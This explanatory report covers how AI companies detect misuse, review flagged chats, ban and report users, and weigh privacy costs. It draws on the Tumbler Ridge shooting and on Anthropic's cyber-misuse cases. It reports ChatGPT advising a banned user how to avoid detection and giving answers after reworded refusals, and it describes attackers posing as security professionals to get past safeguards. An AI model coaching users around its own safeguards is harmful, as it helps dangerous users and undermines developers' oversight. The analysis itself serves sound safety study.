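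Another case involved about 70 fake news websites, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency. The sites looked independent but shared the same hosting, and their articles came from one Claude account. The agency registered the sites over ten weeks in mid-2025. On 11 September, several of them published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other, about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Anthropic describes this as a sign of coordination. Its report covers operations disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so at least eleven weeks seem to have passed between that sign and the ban. By then the sites had published at least 8,913 articles, though Anthropic says it acted early, before they had built a real audience.

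Hackers can do serious damage much faster than that. Anthropic also investigated suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. In one attack, they went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They used one stolen AI key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic banned accounts linked to the group and contacted victims and the authorities. Analysing stored records will often be too slow to stop an attack this fast, though it can stop the next one.

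Anthropic wrote these case reports about its own monitoring, and they include only operations it caught. It says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so they cannot show what typical misuse looks like or how long detection usually takes. Anthropic also reports finding no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. The safeguards may have prevented such activity, or Anthropic may have failed to detect it.

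In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or investigators identified them. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the threat the user posed, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a user who had built working malware but had no known victim would score zero. Adding the points gives that user a score high enough to warrant attention.

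GTG-1002 scored 100 for risk, although it used only 30 attack techniques from a standard catalogue. The median account used 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Across all accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with risk (0.27). A monitor that counted suspicious techniques would therefore have ranked GTG-1002 alongside dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues say GTG-1002 was dangerous because it had Claude chain the techniques together with little human help, and that Anthropic is developing ways to detect this.

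The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but say better detection may explain part of the rise. The study included only accounts whose activity Anthropic knew in enough detail to classify, so some of the rise could also reflect which users Anthropic investigated most closely.

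## Human review, account bans and reports to the police

After software flags a conversation, someone has to decide whether the user meant harm and how to respond. OpenAI's August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most* says that when the company detects users planning to hurt others, it sends their conversations to a small team that is trained on its usage policies and can ban accounts. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement" (quoted in Al-Sibai, *OpenAI Says It’s Scanning Users’ ChatGPT Conversations*). The company said it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

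In April 2026, OpenAI described the process in more detail. Suppose a user asks how long the police take to reach a particular shopping centre, and a classifier flags the question. A reviewer reads the conversation around it and can dismiss the flag if the user is writing a crime novel, or pass the case on for a deeper investigation if the user asked last week how to get a gun without a licence. Investigators then rate the overall risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user information and requires them to keep it confidential, but its statement does not set out the criteria or how far back an investigator may read.

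Other companies organise human review differently. For Claude's computer use feature, Anthropic's reviewers start with the model-written reports described in the previous section. According to Microsoft's documentation for Azure, its reviewers use secure workstations to retrieve individual flagged prompts and need a manager's approval. Google's policies for developers who use its Gemini models also allow authorised employees to assess flagged prompts and outputs. The Microsoft and Google rules mainly concern businesses that build on a model, so reviewers often contact the maker of an app rather than the person who typed the prompt.

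### What human reviewers notice and miss

A classifier estimates how closely a text resembles harmful text, but a reviewer can consider why someone wrote it. Reason's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026) reproduces a court filing by a woman who says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to stalk her. She cites a conversation titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" as evidence of violent plans. The law professor Eugene Volokh read the exhibits and thinks the title probably refers to the man's theory that sleep apnoea in pregnant women starves the fetus of oxygen, though he calls this guesswork. A reviewer who saw only the title could badly misjudge the conversation.

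Reviewers who have the context can still make bad decisions. According to the same filing, OpenAI's systems flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and the company banned him. He appealed, and OpenAI upheld the ban after a careful review. The next day it restored his account and apologised for the inconvenience. Police arrested him in January 2026 on four felony counts, including communicating a bomb threat. These are one side's allegations, but they suggest one way review can fail. A reviewer checking a flag for mass-casualty weapons might reasonably have concluded that he was not building one, without asking whether he was a danger to a particular person.

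Reviewers also disagree with each other, especially over fiction. Someone who writes a violent story with themselves as the killer could be a novelist, a teenager trying to shock, or a person rehearsing an attack. The text may look the same in all three cases, and reviewers usually have no other evidence. They can't question the user or find out whether there are guns in the house.

The job can also harm the people who do it. Reviewers spend much of their time on false alarms, but the real cases can include descriptions of murder or images of child abuse. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by US moderators who said this kind of work had damaged their mental health. OpenAI's new classifier for child abuse images should reduce the number that reviewers have to look at. Business Standard reports that it also gives each image a risk score so that reviewers can start with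 the most urgent.

### Warnings, suspensions and bans

The mildest response is a warning. OpenAI announced rules on child sexual abuse material in ChatGPT in November 2026. Business Today reports that under these rules, a user who asks for such material sees a warning and cannot continue the chat, which also disappears from their history if they were signed in. The warning explains why sexualising children is harmful even when the images are artificial, and directs people who want to stop to services that can help.

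OpenAI may also suspend the account, and emails the user to explain why and for how long. Business Standard and The Indian Express report that suspensions last 24 hours, but Business Today reports that OpenAI has not specified a standard length. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, a permanent ban after a separate review, and a report to the police. The new measures cover personal accounts on the web and in the mobile apps. They do not yet cover business and education accounts, voice conversations or the desktop apps, although OpenAI's ban on such material applies there too.

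In October 2026, OpenAI announced a similar series of steps for violence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. If it ends several chats for this reason, OpenAI may pause the account. ChatGPT will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking, and will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons, even when a question looks harmless. Those last two limits don't require judging the user's intent, but they mean ChatGPT will refuse some historians and curious students.

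A developer can also limit how many requests a user makes, which helps against people who keep rewording a forbidden request. If Astra refuses at the rate it did in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, and each try is again treated as independent, allowing three tries instead of ten would cut an attacker's chance of success from nearly 60% to about 23% (1 − 0.915³). Such a limit only delays a persistent attacker, who can come back the next day or use several accounts, and it inconveniences honest users with a lot of work to do.

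A ban is the most severe sanction a company can impose by itself. OpenAI aims to ban users as soon as it finds a serious enough violation. Since July 2026 it has also alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. Bans are also the usual response to organised misuse. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, Nimmo (2025) reports that OpenAI had disrupted over 40 networks since February 2024, including scammers and covert propaganda operations, by banning their accounts and sometimes sharing what it learned with partners.

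Users can appeal suspensions and bans. Under the November rules, an appeal doesn't restore access while OpenAI considers it, so a short suspension may end before the user gets an answer. The appeal could still matter, because a second violation brings a heavier penalty. But the user has to argue from memory, since the flagged chat is no longer in the history.

Some companies publish how many appeals succeed, but this is a poor measure of how many bans were wrong, because many innocent users will open another account or switch to a competitor instead of appealing. Some guilty users will also appeal, hoping that a hurried reviewer lets them back in.

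### Identity checks and trusted access

A ban applies to an account, and its owner can often create another with a new email address. People can also use ChatGPT without signing in. Developers link accounts through payment details and habits of use, but someone who pays nothing and writes about ordinary things gives them little to match.

An identity check makes it harder for a banned user to come back. Typically, the user photographs an official document and their own face, and a specialist company checks that the document is genuine and the faces match. A developer that keeps a record of whom it has banned can then refuse the same person under a new email address. When OpenAI introduced checks in 2025 for organisations that wanted its most advanced models over the API, it let each identity document verify only one organisation every 90 days. For ChatGPT, OpenAI uses checks more narrowly,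 to let adults prove their age if its software has wrongly estimated that they are under 18 and placed them in the version for teenagers. The verification company Persona carries out these checks.

Checking every user's identity would stop many banned users from simply opening a new account, but it would require companies to store identity documents from people who have done nothing wrong, and it would shut out people who have no documents. It would not stop someone from borrowing a friend's identity or paying a stranger to pass the check. Companies therefore tend to require identification only for riskier services.

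The same kind of check can loosen restrictions for people who need to do sensitive work. In February 2026, OpenAI launched a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, in which individuals verify their identity and companies can apply on behalf of their teams. Anthropic also lets security professionals apply to have some blocks lifted. Without such a programme, an attacker can just claim to be a professional. The GTG-1002 hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms, which is easier than producing documents and an employer who will confirm them.

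Trusted access can also reduce false alarms among everyone else. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 harmless security conversations and 10 harmful ones a day, so about 1% of its flags are correct. If professionals produce 800 of the false alarms and move to a separate service with suitable rules, 200 remain, and nearly 5% of the flags are correct. This assumes that the people behind the 10 harmful conversations don't get verified too. Someone's identity is weak evidence of what they will do, and a thief with a verified user's password gets that user's privileges. The developer therefore still has to monitor trusted accounts, though it can judge them by what is normal for the profession.

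### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The case that has most affected how OpenAI reports users began in June 2025, when Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

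OpenAI's test at the time was whether the activity indicated "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The company also argued that reporting too many people causes harm, because unannounced police visits to people's homes can be distressing. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not seen "credible and imminent planning". That is a harder test to meet, since a person can be dangerous before making a plan, or have a plan they never describe to a chatbot.

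Van Rootselaar soon opened a second account. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026), based on material from her chat history and three unnamed sources, reports that she told ChatGPT about the ban. She said she had named a real shopping mall as the target and herself as the attacker, but claimed the scenario wasn't real. ChatGPT explained why OpenAI would flag such content, then advised her how to avoid being caught again. Over the next eight months she used the account to discuss firearms, homemade explosives and becoming famous as a killer. ChatGPT refused some of her requests but answered after she repeated or reworded them.

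OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who returned, but it discovered the shooter's second account only after her name became public. This seems a serious failure, because she had mentioned the ban in the chat. When a user says the developer has banned them, the developer has an unusually clear reason to look for the earlier account, and a language model could check for such statements with little compute. Many would come from people who had been banned for something minor or were just complaining, but a reviewer could find the old account and check.

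On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five children and an educational assistant before killing herself. More than two dozen other people were injured. Earlier that day she had asked ChatGPT when shootings happen during school hours.

Nobody can know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. The local police had already visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it, so they might have done little more after a call from OpenAI. But the call might also have mattered more than usual, because the police would have learned that someone they already worried about was describing herself as a mass shooter. She had also made a game on Roblox, an online gaming platform, that simulated a mass shooting.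 Neither OpenAI's reviewers, who saw only the chats, nor the police, who saw only what happened at the house, had all of this information.

OpenAI contacted the police after the attack, and Canadian ministers summoned the company to a meeting. In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary promised that OpenAI would give Canadian police a direct contact, improve how it detects returning users and periodically reassess the thresholds in its automated systems. She also wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now helped to assess hard cases, and that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to see a risk of imminent violence. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June.

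According to O'Leary, OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which would be before the shooting. She does not mention any attempt to review cases closed under the old criteria. A company that lowers its threshold can apply the new one to old cases if it still has the records. The cases closest to the old threshold, where staff had argued for a report and lost, would be few enough to reopen.

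In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as Turki (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*.

### The lawsuits

Victims' families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in federal court in California. In September, new plaintiffs, including school staff and students, filed another 30 (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). Eby blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). British Columbia then sued OpenAI as well (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

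By November there were 41 lawsuits over the shooting, and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss them all. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports OpenAI's arguments that the US constitution's free speech protection covers conversations with chatbots and that the company had no duty to tell the police. One plaintiff had invoked a California rule that may require psychotherapists to act when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

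OpenAI also says that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three from November 2025. If this is right, a reviewer who read every message might still not have known where the attack would happen, but it does not settle whether the messages showed that she was dangerous. The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the first account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

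The public may soon be able to judge some of this from the chat records. OpenAI tried to keep them sealed, partly by relying on the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts when certain companies may disclose users' messages. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that a judge found the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, and ordered the release of the records on 8 December 2026 with limited redactions. The Act allows companies to disclose messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life, so it would not have prevented OpenAI from reporting a threat it believed was imminent.

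British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT used personal information in its conversations with the shooter. The commissioner's office ordered OpenAI to produce documents in September, and the company has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### Reports that the law requires

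US law generally leaves a company free to decide whether to report a user who talks about violence. But a provider that becomes aware of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which reviews the report and passes it to the police. The provider does not have to search for such material.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 of these reports for the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. This is not the number of offenders, because OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or image and files supplements when it has more information about a serious case, according to its notes on the equivalent 2025 figures. The page also lists 28 emergency government requests for user data. These differ from the reports because the government had already decided that there was something to investigate.

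The rules on violence are stricter in the European Union. Under the Digital Services Act, a company that hosts users' content must promptly tell the authorities if it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is less clear how far this duty applies to private conversations with a chatbot. In Canada, Owen and Hayes cite Tumbler Ridge in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* as a reason to bring chatbots under a new law on online harms.

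### Over 200 reports in three months

OpenAI used to alert the police to only about 15 to 30 cases of planned violence a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises a later Wall Street Journal investigation. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals. At that pace, the yearly total would be at least 26 times the old one. The comparison is rough because the older figure comes from unnamed insiders and the two figures may not count the same kinds of cases.

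The increase probably reflects the looser criteria, though more users and better detection could also have contributed. The total is still tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users. To judge whether OpenAI chose the right people to report, outsiders would need to know how many cases reviewers considered and rejected, and how often the police found a weapon or a plan rather than only a frightened family. They would also need to know how long OpenAI took to report a case after flagging it, since a warning about an imminent attack is useless a week later. An obvious place for these figures would be the Community Safety Report, which OpenAI plans to publish in early 2027 and update every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

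### Should companies report more people?

Mint describes a meeting in the summer of 2025, well before the shooting, at which OpenAI employees from several departments went through about ten cases. Investigators wanted to notify the authorities far more often. The legal team argued for more privacy, and reportedly echoed views that Altman had expressed.

The case for reporting more people starts from the difference in harm between the two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that a user will attack someone, e the chance that a report prevents the attack, H the harm an attack does, and D the harm of a needless police visit. A report does more good than harm on average if:

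p × e × H > (1 − p) × D

Suppose that an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, and that a report prevents one attack in five. The company should then report anyone whose chance of attacking is above about 0.5%. At that threshold, the police would visit about 200 harmless people for each real attacker, and four out of five reported attackers would still attack. These numbers are invented, but a threshold near this low is hard to reconcile with a requirement that the risk be imminent and credible.

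The answer depends heavily on what the police do with a report. If they prevent only one attack in 50, the threshold in the example rises to nearly 5%. But the police can improve the estimate of p. They may know about a gun licence or an earlier threat, and can sometimes rule a person out without visiting them. A report limited to what they need for such a check would harm an innocent user less than an unannounced visit.

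One case from the summer meeting shows how hard it is to estimate p from conversations alone. A teenager in Texas had used ChatGPT for hours to role-play shooting his teachers and classmates, and had uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI did not report him, and as far as its employees know, he has not hurt anyone. According to Mint, his conversations were at least as specific as those on Van Rootselaar's first account. A rule that caught her would almost certainly have caught him too, and many would say it should have. A visit from someone trained in assessing threats might have been worthwhile even if he never intended to act, but it would have counted as a false alarm if the only test was whether he later attacked anyone.

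Critics of reporting worry more about armed officers arriving during a mental health crisis than about well-trained specialists. *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* (Al-Sibai, 2025) collects their objections and notes that police had killed a man that year during a crisis linked to his use of a chatbot. Someone could also impersonate an enemy, type threats into ChatGPT and wait for the police to raid the enemy's home. A lower threshold for reporting makes this easier, because a less convincing threat would be enough. OpenAI can guard against it by checking whether the account's history and location fit the supposed user, though that means looking at still more personal data. A public defender objected that criminal lawyers, who write about crimes all the time, can't use a service that might report their clients' secrets.

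The strongest objection to lowering the threshold for police reports is that it may stop people from talking about violent thoughts. Someone may tell a chatbot about them because they are afraid to tell anyone else, and may say nothing if they expect to be reported. Suppose a lower threshold leads to 1,000 more reports a year and prevents one attack, but also causes 100,000 people to stop talking about violent thoughts. If talking would have turned just one of them away from an attack, the change produces no net reduction in attacks. This effect is very hard to measure because people who decide not to write leave no record.

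That argument depends on whether talking to the chatbot helps. In Tumbler Ridge, according to Mother Jones, ChatGPT described the shooter in one of her stories as an online "legend". Experts in threat assessment told the magazine that chatbots appeared to have sped up violent thinking in several high-risk cases. Nothing of value would be lost if conversations like these stopped. The case against reporting is much stronger for a chatbot that calms people down and directs them to help than for one that plays along with violent ideas. A developer that relies on this argument has to show which kind it has built.

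OpenAI's revised criteria look like an improvement whichever side is right about the overall threshold. Few people planning an attack will tell a chatbot the place, weapon and date, so a test that requires all three will miss many of the people it is meant to catch. Letting experts weigh other signs makes better use of the evidence, and doesn't by itself require the company to report everyone who writes something disturbing.

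A company could also contact someone close to the user before contacting the police. OpenAI already notifies parents in rare cases when a teenager shows signs of acute distress, and in April 2026 it announced a feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact to be notified when they may need support. A relative can often tell better than a reviewer whether a threat is serious, and a call from a relative is less frightening than a visit from the police. But relatives can also be in danger, as in Tumbler Ridge, where the first people killed were the shooter's mother and brother.

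## What monitoring costs in privacy and how to reduce it

Monitoring can harm people who have done nothing wrong. A stranger may read something intimate, and a stored conversation may leak or end up in court. Software or a reviewer may wrongly flag an innocent user's conversation as misuse. People who know they are being watched may stop asking about sensitive subjects. These problems need different remedies. For example, removing names from a conversation makes it less intrusive for a stranger to read, but doesn't help someone whose account the company closed by mistake.

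### Strangers reading private conversations

Some of the best evidence of what outsiders see in chats comes from a project unrelated to misuse. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation based on leaked documents, revealed that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. OpenAI does this to improve the chatbot, for instance by making it flatter users less. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* notes that Project Lily is separate from the checks for users who might hurt someone. The project could therefore continue even if OpenAI stopped looking for misuse.

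The contractors can see whole conversations. They summarise what the user wanted and score several versions of ChatGPT's reply from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. They don't see usernames, but they see a summary of the user's past interactions with ChatGPT, which sometimes indicates where the user may live. In some of the conversations, users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they said confidential.

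Before a contractor sees a conversation, OpenAI runs it through a model called Privacy Filter, which is meant to remove names, addresses, emails and phone numbers. OpenAI acknowledged to 404 Media that the filter can miss unusual identifying information and details that are personal only in context, particularly in short conversations. For example, "I'm the only vet on the island" contains no name, but anyone who knows the island can identify the writer. Long conversations are also a risk because they can contain more identifying details. A filter that catches 99% of these details has an 18% chance of missing at least one in a conversation that contains 20 (1 − 0.99²⁰, assuming the misses are independent).

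404 Media asked OpenAI where it had told users that people might read their chats. OpenAI did not answer until after the story came out, when it pointed to a help page that mentions human review to "improve model performance". Tom's Hardware found that this notice was at least two years old, so OpenAI had disclosed the practice, though in a place where few users would look. The setting that makes chats available for this review is on by default for personal accounts. One of the reviewers told 404 Media that users probably did not know people might read their chats.

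OpenAI's help page, as of December 2026, lists four reasons why staff or contractors may read personal chats: investigating abuse or a security incident, providing support, handling legal matters, and improving models. Users can opt out only of the last. According to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, Anthropic also has people read real conversations to improve Claude, but told 404 Media that it uses only conversations from users who have turned on a setting that allows this. It removes account identifiers such as email addresses before people read the conversations.

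Project Lily shows that people confide in chatbots without expecting a human reader, and that a conversation can remain personal after a filter has removed the names. Both are likely to be true of flagged conversations too, which will more often be about violence, sex or despair. Project Lily doesn't show how many conversations safety reviewers read.

### Records that courts can demand

OpenAI normally erases a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it. In May 2025, a judge suspended this practice at the request of the New York Times and other publishers, which were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to preserve possible evidence. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most API customers. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions,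 and it did not affect API customers with zero-retention contracts because OpenAI had no record of their prompts.

OpenAI called the demand an overreach and appealed. Its duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but it still holds some user data from April to September of that year. OpenAI says only a small legal and security team can access this data, and only to meet legal obligations.

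The same lawsuit also gave the publishers access to chats. According to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026), the news organisations first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only chats involving the plaintiffs' work. The court rejected this because chats on other subjects could also help show whether ChatGPT competes with the plaintiffs' publications. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order to hand over all 20 million. He accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but thought they were adequately protected by the small size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order on the evidence. He also noted that users had voluntarily given their messages to OpenAI, unlike people whose phones have been tapped.

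*New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that a magistrate judge told OpenAI in March to produce 88 million output logs. The news organisations have since asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs. OpenAI denies violating the preservation order, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026).

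These records existed mainly because ChatGPT saves conversations so that users can return to them, which it would do without any monitoring for misuse. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) dates the 20 million chats to between December 2022 and November 2024, before the preservation order. Monitoring adds copies that users did not ask the company to keep, such as flagged chats and the logs of business customers, and a court can demand those too.

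Stored chats can also leak. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database open to anyone on the internet. The database held over a million log entries, including users' chats.

### Wrongful suspicion and self-censorship

In a well-documented case of wrongful suspicion, a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's infected groin for a doctor in 2021. Google's software flagged the images as possible child abuse, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google refused to restore the account, which held years of his emails and photos. AI companies use similar image classifiers and must also report what appears to be abuse, so the same thing could happen to someone who sends a chatbot a photo of a child's rash.

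Self-censorship is harder to measure. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance in 2013. This suggests that people avoid even lawful reading if they think someone is watching. But those readers feared their government, and people may worry less about a company that scans for weapons requests. Project Lily also suggests that many chatbot users don't know that anyone might read their conversations, so the possibility can't make them censor themselves. If so, telling users clearly about human review would be more honest but could increase self-censorship.

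The evidence from businesses is better. When Anthropic began storing business customers' conversations with its most capable models, many companies in regulated industries found it hard to use those models. In Anthropic's announcement of its alternative, one customer says the new arrangement lets it use AI in parts of the business where it could not before. This comment is promotional, but it is consistent with customers having pushed for a change.

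### How long companies keep conversations

The periods below come from help pages that the two companies published or updated in 2026, including OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *Covered Models*.

| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged conversations | Who may read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal accounts | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | No separate period; OpenAI may keep chats longer for security or legal reasons | Authorised staff and contractors, for the four reasons above |
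| Claude, personal accounts | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | Up to 2 years, and classifier scores up to 7 years | Safety reviewers; also people improving the models, if the user allows training |
| Claude's most capable models, business accounts | 30 days | Longer, with no fixed limit | A small group of approved reviewers, for example after a flag |
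| OpenAI API with zero retention | Not kept | Only images that may show child sexual abuse | Nobody at OpenAI, except for those images |
| Claude with zero retention | Not kept | Whatever Anthropic needs to comply with the law or combat misuse, plus classifier results | Nobody at Anthropic, unless it keeps a record under these exceptions |

Under its 2025 terms for the Gemini chatbot, Google deleted conversations after 18 months by default. If human reviewers had seen a conversation, Google kept it for up to three years, even if the user deleted it.

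In ChatGPT, a "temporary" chat disappears from the user's history, but OpenAI may still keep a copy for safety purposes. Deleting a chat also doesn't remove any copy that OpenAI has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account.

Most flagged conversations are harmless, so keeping them for longer reduces privacy even though it seems reasonable. If the provider of the invented chatbot from earlier sections kept everything the first detector flagged, and kept it for two years, it would hold about 7.4 million conversations, of which only about 69,000 would be harmful. Adding the second detector would reduce the total to about 209,000, of which 146,000 would be harmless. A more precise detector therefore protects privacy in storage as well as in review.

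Anthropic's seven-year limit for scores means that a score can outlast the conversation it was based on. The score reveals much less than the conversation and can help a developer recognise a repeat offender, but once the text is gone, nobody can check whether the score was right. If a nurse's question about overdoses triggered a flag, the flag could stay on file for five years after the question was deleted.

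### Zero-retention contracts

Some businesses have a contract under which the provider does not store their prompts or outputs. Hospitals, banks and law firms want this because they have their own duties of confidentiality. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* explains that such a contract is not part of the standard business plan for Claude and that customers have to qualify. For API customers without one, OpenAI usually removes prompts and outputs from its logs after 30 days.

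Under zero retention, classifiers still examine each exchange as it happens and can block it. Anthropic also keeps the classifiers' results, so it can count how often a customer triggers them. But it can't go back to the text to find out why, or look for a pattern that no classifier detected at the time.

This is why Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models overrode existing zero-retention agreements, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned security managers. Customers could keep zero retention if they stayed with older models. Anthropic promised in its notice on the rule that no employee could read the stored conversations by default. Approved reviewers can gain access, for example when software flags something, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

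Customers objected, and on 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which leaves records and flags with the customer. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of traffic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must then find people to review the alerts. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for internal work with zero retention, but Anthropic can withdraw this permission.

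The arrangement should work well when someone has stolen a customer's key, since the customer wants to stop the thief and knows what its normal traffic looks like. It is much weaker when the customer is the one misusing the model. For example, the French agency that used Claude to write articles for fake news websites would have had no reason to act on a warning about its own account.

In August, OpenAI previewed a rival system called Private Safety Processing, which it planned to start rolling out in September. It also looks for patterns across stored interactions. The records stay with the customer, or on OpenAI's servers in encrypted form with keys that only the customer holds. But when the system alerts the customer to a problem, it also sends OpenAI the problem's type and severity, so OpenAI can act if the customer ignores the alert. A customer who disputes the decision can choose to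 share the relevant conversations, so an innocent customer may have to give up some privacy to clear its name.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows monitoring but requires a company to have a legal basis for each purpose for using personal data, to use no more data than it needs, and to keep it no longer than necessary. A company could argue that its legal basis for misuse monitoring is a legitimate interest in preventing harm, which it must weigh against its users' interests. Improving the chatbot is a separate purpose and needs its own justification. The rules are stricter for information about health, sexuality, religion and politics, which people often discuss with chatbots.

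Companies must also tell people what they do with their data, including who receives it and how long they keep it. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) applies *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 judgment on this duty, to Project Lily. The EU's highest court held that a company must inform people when it collects their data, even if whoever later receives the data cannot identify them. The case arose under a parallel law for EU institutions, but the relevant rules are almost the same. On this reasoning, OpenAI could not defend a failure to inform users by saying its contractors never saw their names.

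The judgment doesn't settle whether OpenAI's help page gave users enough information. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for using personal data without an adequate legal basis, and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The regulator's decision concerned earlier conduct, mainly how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT. OpenAI said it would appeal.

### Showing people less

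The simplest protection is to remove names and contact details before a reviewer sees a conversation. This hides the user's identity from the reviewer but not from the developer, which can keep the link to the account in a separate system. It weakens detection only slightly, because the developer can replace each name with a consistent code that lets a reviewer recognise the same user across conversations, and restore the name only if someone decides to act. But the reviewer may lose useful evidence. For example, if a user has threatened a named neighbour, the reviewer may need the name to check that the neighbour exists.

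A developer can also show reviewers only the flagged passage. If a user mentions a divorce before asking about chemicals, reviewers then see only the question about chemicals. But they will make more errors, both false positives and false negatives, because a violent sentence from a novel can look the same as a threat without the surrounding text. A sensible compromise is to show the passage first and let the reviewer open more of the conversation after recording a reason.

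Software could choose better passages for human reviewers than just the text around the flag. In the Oxford benchmark, monitors that scored only quotations selected by a model caught almost as many harmful transcripts as monitors that read the full transcripts. That model still had to read the whole conversation, so this protects users from human readers but not from automated reading.

Aggregate analysis hides individual conversations from analysts and shows them only groups, as Anthropic's Clio does when the company studies general usage. The developer can learn that fraud is increasing without reading anyone's chats, but it has to identify a fraudster's account to ban it. Anthropic therefore relaxes some of these privacy protections when it uses Clio for safety work.

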